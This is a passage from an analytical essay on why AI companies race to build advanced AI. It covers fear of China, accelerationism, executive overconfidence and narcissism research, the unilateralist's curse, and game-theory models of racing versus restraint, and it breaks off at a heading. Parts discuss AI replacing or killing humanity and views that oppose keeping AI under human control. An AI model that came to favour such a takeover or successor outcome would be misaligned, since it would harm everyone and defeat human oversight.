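Amodei's strongest objection to stopping AI development is that an authoritarian state might then build it first. He imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses in its data centres, which could assign 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to weapons research. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears permanent dictatorship, because human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders and a fully automated army might not.

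In 2024 he therefore favoured an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined them.

The evidence that China is racing towards AGI is weak. Transformer points out that China's main national AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and that the government hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. The Wire China also concludes that China does not appear to be racing. But the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, and the government could start racing once it saw what AI could do. The fear is therefore reasonable, even if talk of a present race is exaggerated, but that doesn't settle whether hurrying is a good response.

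A company motivated mainly by this fear would spend heavily on preventing theft, since a rival who stole a model would catch up at once. Fortune reported in March 2024 that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had compared AI to the atomic bomb, whose secrets Soviet spies stole from Los Alamos, and worried about weak security at American AI labs. Such a company would also worry much less about losing to another American developer than to a Chinese one.

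Support for export controls is less revealing. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called such controls "misguided". Both positions fit the companies' commercial interests, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave Nvidia with fewer customers.

### When the China argument appeared

*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that AI researchers now say China will build superintelligence if they don't, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began". The founders' published emails from May 2015 to September 2016 support this. They name Google, its subsidiary DeepMind and Facebook as rivals, but not China, though parts are blacked out. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won.

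China gave some of OpenAI's founders an extra reason to change a nonprofit structure they already doubted. On 21 July 2017, nineteen months after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. "Maybe another reason to change course," he added. Greg Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes this exchange and a message Brockman had sent eight days earlier, in which he wrote that he, Musk and Sutskever doubted that a nonprofit was still the right structure.

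OpenAI didn't immediately make this argument in public. In April 2018 its strategy director, Jack Clark, told Congress that the United States should lead in AI, but his recommendations in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) didn't name China. They covered ethical norms, education and measuring progress, and he even asked the government to fund more doctoral students from abroad.

The China argument began about five years before ChatGPT's release in 2022, though *Making Sense of the Death Race* links it to the years after. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, the year of Beijing's plan. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) found that talk of an AI arms race had grown more prominent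 over the previous five years.

The objection is harder to apply to Anthropic, which began in 2021. That year a US government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, warned that China's progress in AI "should concern all Americans", so Anthropic's founders could easily have had the same worry. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that they had struggled with the dilemma from the beginning, and that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. But he was recalling this five years later. In his fuller account of the founding, that November, he wrote that they started the company in the hope of making AI safer, and he mentioned authoritarian states only among his current reasons for opposing a pause.

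Fear of China can be a sound reason for OpenAI to build AGI, even though the company adopted it late. Its founders couldn't have cited a Chinese plan that didn't exist in 2015. But that fear didn't cause OpenAI's founding, and its founders were willing to build AGI without it, so they might carry on if the threat from China disappeared.

Anyone who relies on the argument should also ask whether China would agree to slow down. *Making Sense of the Death Race* criticizes the people who used the argument for rarely suggesting a treaty. That criticism no longer applies to Amodei, whose 2026 plan for pacing includes seeking an agreement with China.

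### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and think that most attempts to restrain it do more harm than good. Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made their best-known case in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that almost every improvement in human life depends on intelligence, so making it cheap and plentiful would speed up science, medicine and economic growth. On this view, slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which the manifesto calls "a form of murder". Andreessen also thought that fears of AI deciding to kill people were a basic confusion, because a machine has no desires of its own. If he is right, rules against that danger would slow AI down without making anyone safer.

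He also argued that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to control. People who sincerely fear AI ask for strict rules, and large companies support such rules because they keep out start-ups and free, open models. The public then has to rely on a few approved suppliers. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take half the budget of a start-up that spends $40 million, while Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would earn that amount in less than three hours.

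Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and Amodei's proposal would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An accelerationist could reply that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed limit would gradually cover smaller companies. That is a better reason to revise the limit regularly than to have no rules.

Andreessen's claim about lives depends on the same arithmetic as Amodei's, and they disagree mainly about how large the danger is. Some accelerationists also doubt that AGI is close. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen's firm, called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If powerful AI is far away, strict rules against it may well be premature. But a short delay would then also cause fewer deaths, since the most dramatic cures depend on that AI.

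These arguments continued during the slowdown debate of September 2026. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would lose America its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. The first claim does not support the second, since a government could require safety tests without stopping development. Huxiu reports that venture investors feared large companies would use safety requirements to shut out newcomers.

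Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so his view of regulation matches its interests. If saving lives were his main concern, one would expect him to oppose slow drug approval as energetically as he opposes AI rules, and to reject regulation that would protect his investments from competitors.

Amodei used to accept a milder form of the case against early rules. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and before 2025 it was unclear what the dangers would look like. Even under Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, he wrote, requirements that turn out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the effort. He therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. *The Adolescence of Technology* still recommended limited rules until there was evidence for stronger ones. Later in 2026 he decided there was enough evidence, and called for mandatory outside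 testing and a government power to block dangerous models. This change suggests that his objection to premature rules was honest, since he would probably have replaced a mere excuse with another one.

### AI as humanity's successor

A few people in the field think it might be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. *Making Sense of the Death Race* reproduces an account of an argument between Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has asked listeners to imagine that AI systems take over and kill everyone. "Is it so bad?" he said. He thinks it arrogant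 to assume that humans, who replaced earlier forms of life, should last for ever.

This is a view about what has value, so showing that AI is dangerous isn't enough to refute it. The best argument for it is that thinking and feeling matter wherever they occur. If a digital mind could love, suffer and understand the universe, it seems arbitrary to count its life for less because it isn't human. Many people would also be content for their distant descendants to be very different from them, so they already accept that the human form needn't last.

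But accepting a successor doesn't require accepting the deaths of living people, since children succeed their parents without killing them. The extinction of earlier species doesn't show that killing them would have been right, and a more intelligent being need not be kinder or even conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Page and Sutton that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy. They still oppose the race because they think it would probably produce something of little value, even in the eyes of someone who doesn't favor humans. Someone who wants AI to inherit the world therefore has a reason to go slowly and make sure it deserves to.

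People who held the successor view consistently would accept their own deaths, which self-interest cannot explain. They wouldn't care which company succeeded, and they might oppose efforts to keep AI under human control. The view probably explains little of what frontier developers do today. Sutton doesn't run a frontier developer, and Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019. Altman calls the risk of extinction unacceptable, and Musk objected when Page defended the successor view.

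## Pathological motives and ordinary human error

People can be sincere and still badly wrong, and they can have motives they never state. Critics of the AI companies differ greatly in how serious their accusations are. The mildest claim is that developers make ordinary errors, such as being overconfident, getting used to danger, saying things they don't fully believe, and engaging in motivated reasoning (weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want). A harsher claim is that the industry's leaders have strong dark traits, a term psychologists use for narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and related dispositions, which they measure on a continuous scale. The harshest is that some leaders would accept the end of the world if they were the ones who caused it.

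### The case for ordinary error

*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues at length that ordinary human error explains the race. Yudkowsky and Soares think explaining it by game theory is "somewhat overdoing things". Some people at AI companies say they may as well enjoy a race nobody can stop, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this attitude explains most of the industry. They have some direct knowledge, because they spoke to many of the companies' leaders before those leaders started building AI, but they also oppose the companies.

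Inventors and scientists have often harmed themselves by mistake. Max Valier, an Austrian who had built a rocket car, a rocket train and a rocket plane by 1929, died the next year when an experimental engine exploded. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury during decades of alchemy, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. The statistician Ronald Fisher smoked, and tobacco's defenders used his work to argue that cigarettes might not cause lung cancer. He died of colon cancer, which is 39 percent more common among long-term smokers. Yudkowsky and Soares see a decent chance that his own mistake killed him, but by their figure smoking causes only about 28 percent of colon cancers in long-term smokers, so it probably didn't cause his.

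The examples answer the objection that nobody would carelessly build something that could kill them too. They can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose people who came to a bad end. Fisher and Midgley denied the danger, whereas several AI executives state it openly.

Getting used to risk might explain how someone can state a large danger calmly. If a bridge had a 10 to 25 percent chance of killing even one person, the government would close it at once. Yet AI researchers casually trade double-digit estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team put his between 10 and 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that people in the field no longer notice how shocking such numbers would be in any other branch of engineering.

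Anaesthetists once grew used to risk in a similar way. In the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades despite extensive research. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted a simple set of monitoring standards and cut deaths about a hundredfold. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Hyman and Silver, who think the profession had accepted a death rate that looked excellent compared with the rest of medicine. An anaesthetist with 1,000 patients a year would have lost one every one to ten years, rarely enough for each death to look like bad luck.

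Anaesthetists once tolerated avoidable deaths without malice, and the profession became safer without needing a different kind of person. But they could count the deaths and see whether new standards reduced them. AI developers can't learn from extinctions this way, and a run of good luck can lead them to underestimate the risk, as NASA did after the shuttle's safe flights.

Overconfidence could make the danger look smaller than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters about specific faults in the plan, and puts the chance of trouble at 20 percent at worst. They think people give such numbers when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. Brilliance is little protection against overconfidence. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes in two fields but promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a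 cure for cancer.

However, an executive who only wanted to reassure people could have picked a much smaller number than 25 percent. Executives' overconfidence about themselves may do more harm. Several founders each expected to be more careful than all their rivals, and at most one of them can be right.

Some executives may also not quite believe their own warnings. People can say one thing in public, tell themselves another and expect a third. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that an executive in 2015 could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, and that the funders may have believed it more sincerely than the executive did. Altman's remark about great companies before the end of the world shows no grief or horror, an absence the economist Bryan Caplan would call a "missing mood". Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that people who would never hurt a child can discuss human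 extinction with perfect calm.

The author Sam Harris has noticed something similar in himself. In his 2026 podcast episode *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, he recalled telling an audience ten years earlier that the dangers of AI were fun to think about. He added that nobody enjoys hearing that radioactive waste has made their home uninhabitable, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

A calm manner is poor evidence of what someone believes, though, since surgeons stay calm about dangers they take seriously. Jacob Coxon's account of executives who express their fear in private also counts against the idea, as do remarks Altman once made to the founders of a company, which IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023) quotes from The New Yorker. Altman said he worried about engineered viruses, an attack by AI and nuclear war, and that he kept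 "guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks" and some land he could fly to. Few of these would help against a superintelligence, but keeping them suggests that he thought a catastrophe was possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the race is "normal human behavior". Building AI brings money and status now, while the harm lies in the future, and the reasons to expect it are complicated arguments that people can easily find an excuse to reject. Yudkowsky and Soares think it hardly matters how each executive came to keep building AI.

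This explanation is plausible, but normal people also stop, as the anaesthetists eventually did. It shows how a reckless race is possible, but not why AI has one and other dangerous industries don't. The cause also matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome, because better standards might help people who have grown used to a risk but would do much less about a leader who understood it and didn't care.

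### Overconfidence among chief executives

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured overconfidence in chief executives by how long they kept their stock options. Chief executives' jobs and much of their wealth depend on one company, so a cautious executive should turn options into cash and invest it elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they had ever kept an option into its last year when the shares were already at least 40 percent above the option's exercise price (for example, at $140 when the option was to buy at $100).

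*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) applied this test to 394 large US companies between 1980 and 1994. The odds that a company would make an acquisition were 65 percent higher under an overconfident chief executive. If a company had a 10 percent chance of making an acquisition in a given year under another chief executive, it would have about a 15.5 percent chance under an overconfident one. Investors also disliked these deals more. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90 percent under overconfident chief executives and 0.12 percent under the others. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million.

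These executives generally lost money by holding their options instead of diversifying, so they probably weren't acting on good news about their companies that investors lacked. A taste for risk doesn't explain their behavior as well either, because it would have given them less reason to prefer paying in cash and buying companies in unrelated businesses. Malmendier and Tate got similar results when they searched the business press for executives whom journalists called "confident" or "optimistic".

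The measure has weaknesses. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, calculated it from two newer databases, and each version classed about 40 percent of chief executives as overconfident, compared with about 20 percent in the older data. The two newer versions should have been identical, but their correlation was only 0.56. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, point out that an executive may hold options to defer tax or because the board forbids selling, rather than out of overconfidence.

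Kaplan and colleagues checked the measure against a consulting firm's four-hour interviews with more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs. Sixty-seven later ran public companies, and nine of those counted as overconfident on it. The nine had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and calmness under pressure. This fits what psychologists know about overconfident people, but nine is a very small sample.

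This research supports one part of the case for ordinary error, which is that people can misjudge a danger even when they share it. The overconfident executives kept too much of their own money in the companies they ran, so they were risking it along with other people's.

The test itself is harder to apply to AI. Malmendier and Tate's sample excluded newly listed companies, whose insiders often can't sell freely, so Anthropic wouldn't have qualified. A founder may also keep shares to keep control. But their research can still be used to predict how cash affects overconfident chief executives. Such executives think investors undervalue their companies, so they may avoid projects that require selling new shares. An earlier study by Malmendier and Tate found that these executives' investment depends more on how much cash the company has, especially in companies that rely on issuing shares. If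 Anthropic's leaders are overconfident, they should have become more inclined to overspend after the 2026 offering brought in cash. But they might spend more anyway because of their contracts and pressure from rivals.

### Dark traits

Dark traits such as psychopathy and narcissism could explain why a selfish researcher who understood the danger would stay in the job, which overconfidence can't explain. Such a researcher would stay only if he or she cared almost nothing about strangers, and a person with strong psychopathic traits may care that little. Narcissism could also draw a researcher to bold projects and admiration.

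Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, studied narcissism in 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They combined four indirect signs of it:

- how prominently the annual report displayed the chief executive's photograph
- how prominently the chief executive featured in press releases
- how often he or she said "I", "me" and similar words in interviews
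- how much more he or she earned than the next best-paid executive

Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme and changeable results, but on average they performed no better or worse than other companies. The American Management Association's *The Chief Egotistical Officer* adds that Chatterjee and Hambrick expected narcissistic leaders to do worse in industries more stable than computing, which they thought would suit bold people.

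These are probably the executives most similar to today's AI leaders that anyone has studied in this way. But an average over companies hides what matters most about a catastrophe, which is that another company's success can't make up for it. In ordinary business, if one bold company fails and another makes a fortune, investors who own both may come out even. A leader who makes results more extreme, without making them worse on average, would therefore be harmless to a diversified investor but dangerous in charge of a technology that could kill everyone.

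Later research is mixed. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that link narcissistic chief executives to radical innovation, early adoption of new kinds of technology and better company performance, but also to lawsuits, slower recovery from crises and more fraud. Another study it cites links them to less misconduct. Junge and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to measure narcissism among 12,791 executives at 1,582 US companies. They found substantial though incomplete support for their prediction that narcissistic chief executives appoint other narcissists to their management teams and have higher turnover in those teams. If that holds at AI companies, the executives who are supposed to restrain a narcissistic leader could be narcissistic themselves.

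It isn't clear that chief executives are unusually narcissistic. In several studies, narcissists were more likely than others to become leaders, since they seek power and people often mistake confidence for ability. But Chatterjee and Hambrick thought that extreme narcissists might offend too many people and make too many bad decisions to reach the top. The evidence on psychopathy is also uncertain. In 2021, Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples of adults in Western countries and estimated that about 4.5 percent had psychopathy. The figure was 12.9 percent in samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives. When psychopathy was measured with a stricter test that gives more weight to crime, the figure for the general population was only 1.2 percent.

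None of these studies measured the leaders of a frontier developer.

### Diagnosis from a distance

During the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back, Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, asked whether such people were psychologically fit to make decisions about AI. He noted that the US military screens people who handle nuclear weapons, and he published an illustrative test. He thought its first three parts would rule out any chief executive with a dark personality.

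Screening may be a good idea, but IMD also shows how easily an outsider can read too much into a public figure's words. Watkins took Altman's emergency supplies as a reason to doubt his fitness, but they could also mean that Altman is prudent, takes catastrophes seriously, or enjoys telling a good story. The test includes questions on whether someone takes risks and has made big decisions without consulting others, and most company founders would have to answer yes to at least one of these.

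Public appearances are a poor guide because executives rehearse them and employ people to improve them. *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship* explains that researchers turned to indirect signs because few senior executives answer questionnaires, and those who do may give answers that make them look good.

Indirect signs can be wrong too. One of Chatterjee and Hambrick's four measures relies on the common assumption that narcissists say "I" a lot. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues, 2015) tested this assumption on 4,811 people, using five measures of narcissism, and found a correlation of 0.02 between narcissism and saying "I", which is practically zero. The other three signs may still work, but they partly reflect other people's choices, since boards set pay and publicity departments choose photographs.

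Dark traits are also uncommon, so even a good observer is likely to make mistaken accusations. At the high estimate of 12.9 percent, 129 of every 1,000 executives would have psychopathy. An observer who recognised 80 percent of them and wrongly suspected 20 percent of the rest would accuse about 103 people correctly and 174 wrongly, so nearly two-thirds of the accusations would be false.

Hindsight makes leaders' psychology harder to judge. Malmendier and Tate recall that commentators praised AOL's merger with Time Warner in 2000, then blamed the hubris of AOL's chief executive after the merger failed. They write that such stories are not systematic evidence that these leaders were overconfident. The American Psychiatric Association has told its members since 1973 not to give a professional opinion of public figures they haven't examined.

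### Accepting the end of the world as its author

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has made the most serious accusation. According to The Singju Post, he told Sam Harris in April 2026 that the people leading the AI race "subconsciously have pre-accepted this kind of end of the world". He said "the end of the world has your logo on it", meaning that if AI killed everyone, the company that built it would at least have made humanity's replacement.

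Harris contrasts this with nuclear war. Each side in the Cold War knew that the other didn't want to destroy all life, which gave them a basis for trust even when they weren't talking. He thinks there is no such basis with AI, for two reasons. Someone who believes that AI is inevitable needn't feel guilty about building it. They may also prefer a catastrophe caused by their own AI to one caused by a rival's.

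Even a slight preference of this kind could matter. Suppose safe AI is worth 100 to whoever builds it, costs 10 to build and has only a 5 percent chance of being safe, while everyone loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Suppose also that if the first developer doesn't build it, a rival certainly will, with the same chance of disaster. The catastrophe is equally likely either way, so an ordinary developer compares an expected gain of 5 with a cost of 10 and holds back. A developer who gets satisfaction from authorship worth slightly more than 5 will go ahead. If nobody else were going to build AI, the satisfaction would have to be worth more than 1,000. So even if Harris is right about the vanity, it is dangerous mainly when developers believe that someone will build AI anyway.

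Harris's evidence is nearly all second-hand. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, he repeated a report from an unnamed friend who had interviewed people at the top of AI companies. When pressed on their reasons, they appealed to determinism and said that digital life would inevitably replace biological life, and that this would be good. The friend added that "they feel they'll die either way", so they would rather light the fire and see what happens. Harris had also heard that an unnamed co-founder, asked about a 20 percent chance that everyone dies and an 80 percent chance of utopia, said he would "clearly accelerate". The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025) has the full exchange.

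Bartlett said he had heard almost the same thing from a friend who had talked to the founder of a very large AI company. Both men may have been describing the same conversation, so Bartlett's account adds only limited support.

People can also gamble on utopia without wanting to be responsible for a catastrophe. Someone who expects to die in thirty years and hopes that AI will prevent it could accept those odds out of self-interest. Harris's only named example among people running frontier developers is Musk, who said he would like to be alive to see what happens even if it turned out badly, which is different from wanting credit for causing it.

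The friend's report mentions the view that digital life should succeed humanity, but someone could hold that view without caring who got credit for the result.

When Bartlett asked whether Altman cares about humanity, Harris replied that all the executives do "on some level", and that the technology gives them a way to justify a lack of empathy. But he told Sam Harris that the system had "selected for the psychopathic people". The two descriptions are only loosely consistent. It would be reasonable to treat his account as a warning about what a few people might feel, and to want first-hand testimony before believing it of any particular leader.

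### Selection without unusual people

Selection can produce a reckless project even if everyone involved is sane and kind. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members want only the common good, and in which any member can start something that affects all the others. If each follows their own judgement, the group will act more often than it should, because only one member has to misjudge for the group to act.

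Suppose an AI project is too dangerous to begin, and 20 capable founders each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 88 percent. With five founders it would be 41 percent, and with 50 it would be over 99 percent. To bring it down to 10 percent with 20 founders, each would have to be wrong only about once in 190 times.

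Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Founders would make the same kind of mistake. If a project would really do 10 units of harm, and the founders' estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10, the most optimistic of 20 founders will on average expect about 9 units of benefit. That founder starts the company, even though the typical founder judges the project correctly. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player similarly sets the danger for everyone, but the players there differ in how much they want to win, while the founders here differ only in their mistakes.

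Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each potential founder judges correctly 90 percent of the time. A founder who judges it safe should be 90 percent confident, but if she learns that two equally good judges disagree, her confidence should fall to 10 percent. She may never learn this, because people who decide against founding a company seldom announce it. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that some people in 2015 worried that controlling superintelligence might be very hard, and that "none of them founded OpenAI".

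*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, disputes the usual lesson that people should not act alone. It argues that someone has to act first on any good idea that most people reject, so a rule against acting alone would block good ideas along with bad ones. This objection is strong where people can undo a mistake, since they can keep the inventions that work and abandon the rest, but it is much weaker for a mistake that nobody survives. The post takes the curse to be the claim that people who underestimate a harm are the most likely to cause it, which can be true even if most solo action turns out well.

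The 88 percent figure depends on the founders making separate mistakes. If they all read the same papers and talk to the same people, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance stays at 10 percent. A founder also can't build frontier AI alone, so investors and engineers can refuse to help. But they also self-select. A company that needs 1,000 engineers can hire the most willing 1 percent of 100,000 qualified ones.

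This kind of selection probably explains the first companies better than the later ones. Once somebody has started, others can join without believing the project is safe, because they think it will happen anyway.

### Telling character from selection

The people building AI worry less about it than Yudkowsky and Soares do, as we would expect if honest misjudgement explains who builds it. But Amodei and Musk have put the chance of some form of disaster at 10 to 25 percent, which is too high for someone who has judged the project safe. For the unilateralist's curse to fit them, they would have to be wrong about something else, such as how much their own company reduces the danger. Motivated reasoning could easily support a belief like that, because it is flattering and hard for outsiders to check.

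A better test would compare founders with equally able people who had the chance to start or join an AI company and declined. If selection works through mistakes, the two groups should have similar characters but different estimates of the danger or of their own usefulness. If it works through dark traits, their estimates could be similar, but the founders should care less about other people. Researchers would need assessments made before anyone became rich or famous, like the interviews Kaplan and colleagues used, conducted before most of the candidates became chief executives. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI.

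Both kinds of selection could operate at once. Suppose 10 percent of the people able to found an AI company have strong dark traits, and they are three times as likely as the others to found one. They would then make up 25 percent of founders. That share is worrying because a single leader can do so much, but most founders would still not have strong dark traits.

An AI leader's behaviour outside AI would also help distinguish callousness from error. A callous person would probably treat employees and business partners badly even without a great cause to justify it, whereas someone who has only misjudged AI might be considerate in everything else. The testimony would have to come from people with nothing to gain, but former colleagues of a billionaire often have lawsuits, shares or friendships to consider.

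Harris's claim leads to the narrower prediction that a leader who wanted personally to create superintelligence would refuse to hand the work to a more careful rival, even on generous terms. OpenAI's decision to drop its promise to step aside is consistent with this, but a wish to stay in business could also explain it.

Replacing a company's leader would be the closest thing to an experiment on whether the leader's character affects its speed. If the company slowed down under a new chief executive while its rivals and finances stayed the same, the previous one's character or judgement probably mattered. If nothing changed, the cause would be the pressures of the job, or a board that had chosen the same sort of person again. OpenAI came close to providing such a test in November 2023. Its interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, had written two months earlier that he was in favour of slowing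 down, but Altman was back within days.

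## Is hurrying in the developers' own interest?

Ordinary self-interest can explain why a developer races if racing is its best selfish move, and we don't need to assume that the people in charge are deluded or unusual. But if racing is bad even for the developer that does it, error, sincere belief or momentum must be part of the explanation.

### People racing and a situation that rewards racing

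Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes the claim that people are trying to build AI very fast from the claim that going fast serves their own interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are badly mistaken about what would win them a prize.

People who say they must win the race use that claim to justify endangering everyone else. They also use it to justify not negotiating, since they assume their rivals will never stop. Both arguments depend on racing being in a developer's own interest. If it isn't, a rival might be glad to stop once it understood this.

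Grace works through some simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In an ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side with more weapons takes 10 from the other. Each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both build and end up 1 worse off than if neither had. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 if neither side builds, so a side whose rival holds back should hold back too. But if the rival builds, holding back has an expected payoff of −10 and building −6, so the side should build too.

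With these payoffs, the race is an ordinary arms race again if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent. Above 90 percent, nobody gains by building, even if a rival builds, so people would need only good information to coordinate. Grace made up the numbers, and she argues only that nobody can assume the AI race is an arms race.

In another of her examples, one side does best to put everything into safety, although this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. The rival puts all its effort into speed and is more likely to misuse a success, and unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. Those conditions seem to favor racing, but safety is the better choice because half of the side's safety work also protects the rival's AI. If safety methods spread less easily than that, the answer could change.

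In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. In 2026 she compared developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

Like the wooden horse, advanced AI is a prize that may destroy its winner, but refusing it offers less protection. A city that left the horse outside would be safe from the soldiers hidden in it, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had built nothing. A developer can therefore lose by racing but lose more by standing aside, as in the races with negative expected value described earlier.

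### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks coming second would be a disaster. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even allow a country to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

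He also thinks a treaty would break down. Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built some more gained little. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like complete nuclear disarmament, where the first country to cheat could dominate everyone.

Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that in the pessimists' view, building AGI also sets it off. A country that held back from building AGI would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

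Aschenbrenner's position is more cautious than a call for speed. He thinks a close race would be the most dangerous situation, and wants the democracies to be two years ahead instead of two months so that they can use part of the lead to work on safety, perhaps by stopping for six months at a critical point. The United States would offer China a deal once China could see that it would lose. In his chapter on superalignment, he calls controlling superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem, and says he is "not a doomer".

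His argument therefore supports hurrying early only if the leader uses its lead to slow down later. Like other arguments about China, it doesn't explain why one American company hurries to get ahead of another.

### When building alone stops paying

The August 2026 post that quotes Ash, written by a philosophy teacher, answers him with a model of two sides that can each build superintelligence or hold back. Winning safely is worth W, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −W, and a catastrophe is worth −D to everyone. The chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is q. The expected payoffs are:

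- If neither side builds, both get 0.
- If one side builds alone, it gets (1 − q)W − qD, and the other side gets −(1 − q)W − qD.
- If both build, each gets −qD, because equal chances of winning and losing W cancel out.

Suppose the rival holds back. Building is then better than holding back only if (1 − q)W − qD is more than zero. Moving the terms with q to the other side gives W > q(W + D), so building pays only if:

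q < W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 percent is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because a side that broke a shared halt would make itself worse off. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because if the rival builds, building improves a side's payoff by (1 − q)W, whatever the size of D. The game above the threshold is therefore a stag hunt, in which each side should hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

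*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the loss from coming second doesn't affect the threshold, because a side deciding whether to break a shared halt isn't about to lose to anyone. The prospect of Chinese dominance, however terrible, can't make an American breakout worthwhile while China is holding back, though it does make trusting China riskier.

### How much trust restraint needs

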